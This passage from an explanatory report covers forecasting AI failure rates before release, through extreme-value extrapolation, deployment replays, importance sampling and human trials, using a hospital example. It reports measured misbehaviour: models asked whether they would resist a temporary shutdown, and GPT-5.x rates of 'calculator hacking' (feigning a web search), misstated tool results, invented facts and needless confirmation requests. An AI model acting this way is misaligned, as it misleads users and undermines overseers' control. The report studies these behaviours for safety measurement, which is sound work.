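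A hospital chatbot, for example, might be meant to give visiting hours in plain prose but very occasionally start its reply with "Roses are red". The developer can calculate the chance of those exact words from the model's token probabilities, without sampling millions of answers. Among the developer's 1,000 test queries, the highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000. The tenth highest, about what the riskiest of 100 queries would have, is one in a million. To keep the arithmetic short, the table uses a line through these two points instead of ten.

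| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | −ln p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 4.1 | −1.41 |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.41 to the score, which is the same as multiplying −ln p by two thirds. If the developer put each of the 1,000 queries to the chatbot once, it would almost certainly see no rhyme, yet the method forecasts that one query in 100,000 will draw a rhyme about 1.7% of the time. The double logarithm also keeps the forecast below 100%. The probability rose a hundredfold from 100 to 1,000 queries, and extending that growth rate would give 100% at 100,000 queries and an impossible 10,000% at a million.

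### Why the points should lie on a line

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs such as the worst flood in a century. Take the highest of many independent draws from one distribution. As the number of draws grows, the suitably rescaled maximum can settle into only three families of distribution, whatever the original looked like. In the Gumbel family, the chance that the maximum M exceeds a level x is

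P(M > x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(x − μ)/β) for large x

where μ sets the location and β the spread. The logarithm of the right-hand side is (μ − x)/β, a straight line in x. The tail of the individual scores has the same shape as the tail of their maximum, so the logarithm of S should also fall in a straight line.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues expect them to by analogy with scaling laws, which is a reason to try the method but not a proof. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is a kind of optimisation, like training, where the logarithm of the loss tends to fall linearly with the logarithm of compute. The loss is −ln p, so −ln(−ln p) should rise linearly with ln n.

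A forecast may also be poor even when the scores belong to the Gumbel family. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that normally distributed scores belong to the family, but their log survival curve still bends at the sample sizes testers use. Extending a straight line from such a curve tends to overestimate risk. With some other distributions, the curve bends the opposite way and the line underestimates risk.

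### Three kinds of risk and how well the method forecast them

The 1.7% in the chatbot example is what Jones and colleagues call worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n queries. A developer may care more about aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For the chatbot, the combined risk across 100,000 queries is roughly 10%, because many queries with small probabilities add to the risk from the worst one. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the behaviour frequency estimated from the line is about one query in 2.6 million.

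To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They calculated the probability that various Claude models would give a fixed harmful answer or, for behaviour frequency, a revealing keyword from that answer. They then made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries and compared them with results for much larger sets. Their baseline, the log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the scores and uses it to estimate the extremes, so it depends mostly on ordinary queries. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a factor of ten.

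| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been wrong by factors of hundreds or thousands. With 900 test queries and a target of 90,000, the share within a factor of ten rose to 86%. The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. The extreme-value method underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%, while an unbiased method would do so about half the time.

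A fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled real answers and counted those containing the keyword anywhere. The average error for worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. This test had less room for large errors, because a few hundred samples can't measure probabilities of one in a million.

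The method also worked for some behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up an assistant for a particular job. They then gave the same model these prompts with multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist a temporary shutdown. The method's average error for worst-query risk on single questions was 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Where no test prompt had made the bad option the more likely one, the method's error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. A model's multiple-choice answers may differ from how it behaves in actual use.

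These tests extrapolated by up to three orders of magnitude. Forecasting from 1,000 tests to a billion uses means extrapolating by six, and checking such a forecast beforehand would take about as many queries as the deployment itself. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so the forecast depends on which queries are in the test set. If −ln p for the chatbot shrank to three quarters of its value with each tenfold increase in queries, instead of two thirds, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.6% instead of 1.7%.

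### When the tests miss a kind of query

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that the model doesn't change. Even when both assumptions hold, a small test set can miss a rare and risky kind of query. Suppose one prescription in 10,000 gives the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, and the model often gets these wrong. A test set of 1,000 prescriptions has a 90% chance of containing none of these, but 100,000 later prescriptions will contain about ten. If the test set contains none, a line fitted to it describes only the ordinary prescriptions.

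Schwarzer and Niekum found errors in the dangerous direction on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model would start its reply with an offensive word. The extreme-value forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. So the 34% figure from the Claude tests doesn't show that the method errs on the safe side in general. (Schwarzer and Niekum's own remedy is to train models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast.)

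Forecasts get worse when the later queries differ from the tests. Schwarzer and Niekum ran an experiment in which a model had to keep a password secret. When they fitted the line only to the mildest attempts to extract the password and forecast the results of stronger ones, the average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by the usual statistical measures and still have very different extremes, if the deployment is large enough. A hospital that compares its average prescription in 2028 with its average in 2026 could miss such a difference.

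When Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword requests without trying to defeat any safeguards, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the riskiest of 25 rewordings. They could still use a smaller test set to predict the worst-case risk on a held-out set of reworded requests. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every original request had versions in both sets. New users will also ask about things the test set doesn't cover.

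The hospital cannot apply the method in 2026 because nobody can sample answers from the 2028 model, so there are no elicitation probabilities to extrapolate from. A forecaster could fit lines for several older models and extrapolate a and b, but a new training method could change both. The queries will also change, and attackers will adapt to a public chatbot's defences. For now, the hospital can plan how many prescriptions the model will check and decide what counts as a failure. It can then apply the method once the supplier has a finished model.

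### Forecasts that OpenAI checked after release

A developer can run a finished model on past conversations and use its failure rate as a forecast. OpenAI researchers proposed this in 2025. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared such forecasts with what happened after release. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and tracked 20 kinds of bad behaviour. An AI grader identified these behaviours in the same way before and after each release.

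The typical forecast was quite good. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7. The errors varied a lot between behaviours. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Observed rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed rate for GPT-5.4 |
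|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have run a search. The simulation predicted that its rate would fall sharply, but the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. A forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 would have been much closer.

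The simulation predicted 11 of the 20 behaviours better than the assumption of no change did, but its average score was no better, so the results didn't support the researchers' main hypothesis. It did better for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least that factor for those behaviours, and nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be. The simulation had a clearer advantage over OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that drew bad behaviour in the past. Across three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, compared with 7 for the usual tests.

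The timing also weakens the evidence a little. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. The table shows their revised forecasts, which they made with an improved simulation and filed on 20 April, after the release. OpenAI therefore didn't have the revised forecasts when it decided to release the model. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the day after filing, so they couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit the results.

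To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages were the real ones, so any remaining error came from the simulation. Simulation error accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a simulator more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the releases were only months apart, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a large change in a model's capabilities. Failure rates also varied from week to week under the same model, typically by more than they differed between successive models, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this.

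To replay sessions of OpenAI's coding agent, the researchers had another model simulate the tools. This model had access to the original session, a copy of the code and past tool results. Given a real session and a simulated one, a detector picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. When the simulating model didn't have the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

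Outsiders such as the hospital rarely have access to a developer's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data, and they identified the better of two models 64% of the time. This is accurate enough for a rough check on a supplier's figures, at least for ordinary chat.

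### Failures too rare for a replay

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still happen 5,000 times in a billion messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a replay of a million conversations.

Importance sampling can measure much rarer failures without a larger test. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe copy that fails often, then correct for the difference. If the copy gives an answer x with probability q(x) and the original gives it with probability p(x), each harmful answer from the copy counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure. Suppose the failure is a reply that starts with "Roses are red", which the copy gives 10% of the time and the original gives 0.001% of the time. Among 500 replies from the copy,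 about 50 will start this way, and each counts as 0.0001 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0001/500, or 0.001%, which matches the original's rate. Testing 500 replies from the original would almost certainly have found no failures.

In tests by Angell and colleagues, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to give about the same answers. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, report needing 30 times fewer samples on a small model with the help of a less safety-trained version. The hospital, unlike a developer, has no such version, and Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) needs neither, because it uses only prompts and answers.

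Williams and colleagues suggest a similar correction for replays. A developer would replay more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then give each a lower weight in the final failure rate. This could reveal rare failures on the kinds of requests people already make. It wouldn't help with failures that arise only when a model gains a new tool or ability, because the old conversations may never lead the model to use it.

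## From a capable model to results for the people who use it

The hospital can replay last year's prescriptions to find out how often the model misses a dangerous dose, but not how many dangerous doses will reach patients, because that also depends on staff. A pharmacist has to believe the model's warning and contact the doctor, and the doctor has to change the prescription. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model flags 98% of dangerous doses, pharmacists act on 80% of those flags and doctors accept 90% of the pharmacists' objections. The hospital then stops 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 71% of dangerous doses. A much better model that flags 99.8% would raise this only to 72%, unless people also responded to its warnings differently.

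### Testing whether a score predicts an outcome

Criterion validity is the agreement between a test score and an outside outcome, and it can be concurrent or predictive. For concurrent validity, researchers measure the score and the outcome at about the same time. The form that matters for forecasts is predictive validity, which concerns whether the score predicts performance in actual use (Caban, 2026, *Measurement Without Validity*).

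To test a pharmacy exam in this way, a researcher would give the exam to several models, have pharmacists work with each model on similar prescriptions, and count the dangerous doses that get through. She would assign pharmacists to models at random, so that no model looks good just because the best pharmacists chose it. Then she would compare the order of the models on the exam with their order on the ward, for example with Spearman's rank correlation:

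ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose the five models ranked 1 to 5 on the exam come second, first, third, fifth and fourth on the ward. Then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. A random order would score at least as high about 7% of the time. Stronger evidence would require more models, and each one needs its own trial with people.

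Such tests are rare. In a review of 84 papers that Caban cites, 83% measured technical performance, 30% included human-centred evaluation and only 15% combined the two.

Bengio and colleagues write that test results before release do "not reliably predict real-world utility or risk", a problem they call the "evaluation gap". They attribute it to outdated tests, narrow tasks and contamination (the model having seen the test questions in training). The gap is wider in some areas than in others. They also cite studies in which programmers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20–30% faster.

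### Medical chatbots alone and in people's hands

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the clearest measurements of the gap, from a trial with 1,298 members of the British public. Each participant received up to two of ten written scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five responses, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

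The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly internet search. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Model | Model alone | Model in conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
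| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

Part of the loss came from incomplete messages. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also responded inconsistently to small differences in wording. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

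The rest of the loss came from how people used the answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants then listed conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right ones from the suggestions. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used a chatbot. The models alone chose the right response 56.3% of the time on average, but people with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing a response.

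Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' results, so they would have given developers little help in predicting those results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to the real participants' results. The two groups' results were weakly related for the choice of response, with real participants doing only 2 to 3 points better on a scenario when simulated patients did 10 points better. Caban describes a similar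 problem in tests of customer-service agents, where changing the model that played the customer moved success rates by up to 9 points.

Measurement error probably makes the MedQA result look somewhat worse than it is. Some scenarios had few matching questions, only six in the case of tinnitus. In classical test theory,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)

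where reliability is the share of the variation that isn't measurement noise. If the true correlation is 0.8 and both reliabilities are 0.5, researchers will observe only 0.4. But noise can't explain why people with chatbots did so much worse than the chatbots alone.

Participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and a frightened patient might ask more questions. The most important limitation is that the data come from August to October 2024, so the three chatbots are several generations behind those of December 2026.

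### When doctors and students use the advice

Medically trained users get better results. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In a case of a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. These students could probably describe a case in medical terms and judge the reply better than the British participants. They also received a prepared case, so they didn't have to work out which of their own symptoms mattered.

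*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians on questions, first without a model and then with one. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and resisted the model's advice 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

Citations had a large effect on both figures:

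| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Resisted incorrect advice | 92% | 35% |

Whether such citations improve the final answers therefore depends on how often the model is right when it and the physician disagree. Among the cases in which exactly one of them is right, let w be the share in which the model is right. The physician ends up with the right answer in a share 0.77w + 0.35(1 − w) of these cases with a supporting citation and 0.34w + 0.92(1 − w) without one. The two shares are equal at w = 0.57. Below that, physicians would do better without the citations, because they would trust the model's advice less.

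The calculation assumes that the citations caused the difference. This is uncertain because the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and those who already found the advice convincing may have been more inclined to say that a source supported it.

Product design matters too. Barr (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, compared chatbots built on the same language model. Some of the 802 participants used an agent that guided them through preparing for a doctor's appointment, while others used a chatbot with minimal instructions. The guided version helped more. Clinicians' ratings of the conversations did not correlate significantly with the participants' own, so a developer that optimises for one can't count on improving the other. Barr measured preparation for the appointment and leaves the effect on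 clinical outcomes to later research.

### The speed-up that programmers expected

Software development has the best record of forecasts that researchers then checked in a trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR studied 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time.

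The researchers also gave experts in economics and machine learning detailed information about the study and asked them to predict the result. The right-hand column shows each figure applied to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source | Change in time with AI | Time for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
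| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

Everyone forecast that AI would save the programmers time, but it slowed them down. Even after finishing, the programmers still believed it had saved them time. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the forecasts.

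The experts' forecasts were in line with earlier experiments, which had found speed-ups of 21% and 56%. But those experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server. The programmers in Becker and colleagues' trial worked on large, demanding projects they already knew well. The researchers examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to the setting, so the researchers warn against applying the result to other programmers or to later models.

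### Why the follow-up is hard to read

In August 2025, METR began a larger study with newer tools, covering more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for those ten (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Taken at face value, a clear slowdown had become a probable speed-up in less than a year, but the slowdown was measured on all 16 original programmers, not just the ten who returned.

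But many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse.

Suppose, for example, that AI cuts the time needed by 10% on 60% of tasks and by 60% on the other 40%, and that all tasks take equally long without it. The true average saving is 30%. If programmers withhold half of the tasks on which AI helps most, the study measures a saving of 22.5%. If they withhold all of them, it measures 10%. As AI becomes more useful, people may withhold more tasks, so the measured saving can stay flat while the true saving grows. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably too low, and calls the data only very weak evidence of the gain's size.

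Other methods tend to err in the opposite direction. In another study, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The staff had finished the tasks about 1.5 to 13 times faster than estimated. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain. One reason, which Epoch AI explains in a similar analysis of OpenAI's programmers, is that some of the code would not have been worth writing by hand. If a program takes one hour with AI and 13 without it, but is worth only two hours of someone's time, the gain is one hour, not 12.

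Asking people how much AI helps them is no better. METR (2026) warns in its own survey that participants in the 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

### Novices in a laboratory

Forecasts of misuse also depend on the people using the model. A model may answer expert questions about biology well, but someone without training still has to understand the answers and do the practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little experience of biology. Over 39 sessions in a real laboratory, 77 randomly chosen participants had access to language models and the other 76 had the internet only. Access to the models made no significant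 difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

A trial of this size can miss a moderate effect. With success rates around 20%, for example, the difference between the groups would have had to reach roughly 13 percentage points to count as significant. The models also date from mid-2025. So although the result is a good reason not to infer risk directly from a knowledge test, it isn't grounds for reassurance about the models of 2028.

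### Faster coding and slower review

Studies of ordinary workplaces can cover far more people than METR's trials did, but many only count output. Becker and colleagues cite studies that found increases of 14–51% in measures such as lines of code and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). AI can raise such counts without making anyone more productive, for example if programmers write longer code or split one change into several.

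Other data cover what happens after an individual finishes a task. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, reports that the company Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than those gains.

A bottleneck in review can limit how much a team releases even when its members write code much faster. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and its reviewers can check 13. With AI, the team writes 28, an increase of 180%. If the reviewers work no faster, the team can release only 13, an increase of 30%, and 15 more changes join the review queue every week. Writing code even faster would only lengthen the queue. Up to 13 changes a week, writing more does lead to more releases, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the team's first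 small gains would overestimate later releases.

Even with faster review, users might not benefit much. Programmers may use AI for work that isn't worth releasing, and users have limited time to try new software.

At the hospital, the pharmacists could be the bottleneck. If they can investigate 120 warnings a day and the model issues 200, finding more real dangers may not prevent more harm unless the model also raises fewer false alarms or ranks its warnings well. Hospitals have had this problem with older software. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a widely used Epic model for detecting sepsis that missed 67% of cases and wrongly raised alerts for 18% of patients, despite strong results in internal tests.

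### Do benchmarks predict even related tests?

Predicting results for people is difficult, so it's useful to know whether benchmarks at least predict performance on similar tasks that don't involve people. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested this for common sense in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They ran 23 models from six families on four well-known commonsense benchmarks and on eight other tasks that require unstated everyday knowledge, such as understanding an indirect request or recognising sarcasm.

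Their hardest test was close to real forecasting. They fitted a formula to five of the families, used it to predict scores for the sixth, and repeated this until each family had been left out once. They first used only model size and scores on three tests unrelated to common sense, then added the commonsense scores. R² measures how accurate the predictions are. It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for predicting the average every time, and negative for anything worse. The table shows the two tasks whose predictions improved most, using the best version of the formula for each.

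| Task | R² without commonsense scores | R² with commonsense scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking what someone wrongly believes | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| Judging whether physical events are plausible | 0.04 | 0.45 |

For these two tasks the benchmarks were clearly useful, even for unfamiliar families. Predictions also improved for a task about the assumptions behind a sentence. But the formula never beat the simple average on sarcasm or on a task about emotions in context. For the other three tasks, the result depended on how the researchers scored the answers.

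A buyer who chose a model by its benchmark rank would often have chosen badly. A model's rank differed by six places on average between a benchmark and a task, and the two lists of top three models typically had only about one model in common. Choosing a benchmark from the same area as the task, such as social reasoning, was little help, because overall the rankings in such pairs agreed less than those in pairs from different areas. Removing or rewriting faulty benchmark questions didn't improve the predictions either.

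The models were fairly old, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and some of the tasks had very few questions. The one about emotions had only 31, so chance alone could move a model's score by about 9 points. A larger version might be more predictable. But all eight outcomes were written tests, and a benchmark that can't predict another written test is unlikely to do better at predicting results with people on a ward.

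### Ranking agents by how well their rank lasts

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose making predictive validity part of how the field ranks AI agents. They start from a contest in which 149 teams built agents to handle industrial equipment maintenance. For 20 teams in the planning track, the correlation between the public ranking and a later ranking on hidden tasks was 0.69. For 13 teams in the execution track it was −0.13, so the public ranking did not help predict the later one. With so few teams, however, the true correlation in that track could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45.

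Under the proposal, a developer would test agents on new cases in three increasingly demanding ways. The mildest uses held-out tasks of the same kind. The second ranks agents on some types of equipment and checks the ranking on another, for example from chillers to hydraulic pumps. The third rewords the tasks, renames the machines or adds irrelevant details. Each agent c would then get the score

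PV(c) = α × (average result) − β × (variation in its rank across the tests) − γ × (spread of its results between tasks)

An agent that does slightly worse on average could therefore rank higher if its results are steadier. Patel and colleagues haven't yet fixed the weights α, β and γ or shown that the score predicts anything better than a plain average. They have named results that would refute their position, including a correlation of at least 0.85 between the original and new rankings in most of the tests, which would mean the ordinary leaderboard is good enough.

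The second kind of test is the most useful for the hospital. A supplier could rank its models on prescriptions from some wards and check whether the ranking holds on others. This would still leave out the pharmacists, so a model ranking that holds across wards does not guarantee that the ranking of patient results will hold too.

### Will better models and practised users close the gap?

A common reply is that the disappointing trials used weak models and inexperienced users, and the programming evidence partly supports this. The 16 programmers in METR's first study took 19% longer with AI. The ten who returned for the second study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the selection problem probably makes that estimate of the gain too low. METR's later pilot with Claude Fable 5 also found a speed-up, but it compared two models and had no group without AI.

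In medicine, newer models haven't always given better advice, even when tested without users. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 cases to 22 versions of ChatGPT, ten times each. The models had to decide whether someone needed emergency care, other medical care or none. The most accurate, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models showed no overall improvement, although reasoning models got better at recognising cases that needed no doctor. Those models are now out of date. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results for users or just widen the gap between the two.

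A better model can also make its users less careful. If a model gives wrong advice in a share e of cases and users catch a share r of the errors, the share of errors that get through is

e × (1 − r)

If the model's error rate is e = 4% and users catch r = 60% of the errors, the rate of uncaught errors is 1.6%. If a new model halves the error rate to 2%, but users trust it so much that they catch only 20% of the errors, the rate of uncaught errors is still 1.6%. The physicians' response to citations suggests that something like this could happen, since citations made them more likely to accept both good and bad advice. But a model could also become so accurate that the loss of vigilance doesn't matter. With an error rate of 0.5%, the rate of uncaught errors is at most 0.5%, even if users catch none.

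With practice, users may learn what to ask and when to be sceptical, and the guided chatbot in Barr's study suggests that good design can replace some of that experience. But general familiarity with AI may not be enough. In the 2025 trial, 93% of the programmers had used language models before, although only 44% had used Cursor.

Long use can also weaken people's own skills. Mondal and Bhardwaj define the utility of a system as the change in what a person can achieve:

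utility = capability after using the system − capability before

How much an AI system appears to help depends on whether "before" means the person's ability before they ever used AI or their present ability without it. Suppose a pharmacist catches 90% of dangerous doses before the system arrives, and a year later catches 97% with it but only 80% without it. The system adds 17 points to her present unaided ability but only 7 to her original ability, and when it is down, patients are less safe than they were before the hospital bought it. Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases in which AI was less useful than its test results suggested, several of them about declining skills. They looked for such cases, so the collection can't show how common the problem is.

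To find out whether the gap is closing, researchers would have to repeat the same trial with each generation of models, using similar people and tasks and a group without AI. None of the studies above does this cleanly, and METR's attempt shows how hard it is to keep a group without AI. The hospital could start now, while its pharmacists still check every prescription by hand. It could randomly choose some of them to receive warnings from the supplier's current model, count the dangerous doses each group stops, and repeat the trial when the next model comes out. Two or three rounds are too few for a reliable trend, but they would show whether models with higher exam scores have so far led to fewer dangerous doses on its wards.

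## When the setting itself changes

The best evidence the hospital can get today would come from repeated trials on its own wards, but each trial tests the model only on the wards as they are that year. By the end of 2028, doctors will have found other uses for the model, it will exchange data with other AI systems, regulators may have changed their rules, and staff will have read forecasts of how often it fails. No test of the model on its own can include these changes, because they happen only after many people start using it and models like it.

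### People find new uses

A developer tests a model on the tasks it expects people to bring. Once people see what the model does well, they bring it harder or different work. Zhou and colleagues describe users who, over a long period, adapt their requests to what has succeeded and failed before. The mix of tasks therefore depends on how good the model is, and a better model can fail more often because people give it harder tasks. The numbers below are invented.

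| | Success on routine cases | Success on hard cases | Share of hard cases | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 95% | 50% | 10% | 90.5% |
| New model, old mix | 98% | 75% | 10% | 95.7% |
| New model, new mix | 98% | 75% | 50% | 86.5% |

A forecaster who predicted 95.7% would have been right about the model but nine points off on the outcome. Doctors at the hospital might also start asking the checking model to suggest doses instead of checking them, and its success rate at that task would be unknown because nobody has tested it. The supplier would find such requests in its records afterwards, but replaying last year's prescriptions would not reveal them.

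New users also change the setting. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week in early 2026. In some countries over half the population used AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. The next few hundred million users will often write in other languages and do other kinds of work, so failure rates measured among today's users may not hold for them.

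### Many systems working together

Suppose ten AI agents handle a prescription in sequence, each is right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result. If their errors are independent, the chain succeeds 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4% of the time and fails 9.6% of the time, compared with 1% for a single agent.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that with n agents this factor can't exceed n, as long as the team fails only when an agent's own error survives to the end. It also cites measured factors of 17.2 for agents that work separately and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator. A factor of 17.2 would exceed the bound for any team of fewer than 18 agents, so in a team that small, either combining the results created new errors or the paper and the source it cites count errors differently. If a coordinator catches a share d of the errors, the bound falls to n(1 −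 d). A drop from 17.2 to 4.4 is what one would expect if the coordinator catches about 74% of them.

Forecasts of how well a particular team of agents will do are still weak. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) fits a formula to 260 combinations of models, team designs and tasks from six benchmarks. The formula predicts performance from the models' general ability, features of the task and measures of coordination, and it explained 37% of the variation in cross-validation. With a budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, teams with a hybrid design, which mixes central and direct coordination, took 44.3 turns, 6.2 times as many as a single agent. That left them about 110 tokens per turn instead of 670. Beyond three or four agents, each had too few tokens to reason properly, which a test of one agent with the whole budget would not have revealed.

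Suppose the hospital instead uses ten copies of a model to check each other, and each copy misses 1% of dangerous doses. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten copies miss a given dangerous dose is 10⁻²⁰. If the copies have exactly the same blind spots, the chance is 1%. If only a tenth of each copy's misses come from shared blind spots, the chance is about 0.1%. Testing a single copy would show the same 1% miss rate in all three cases.

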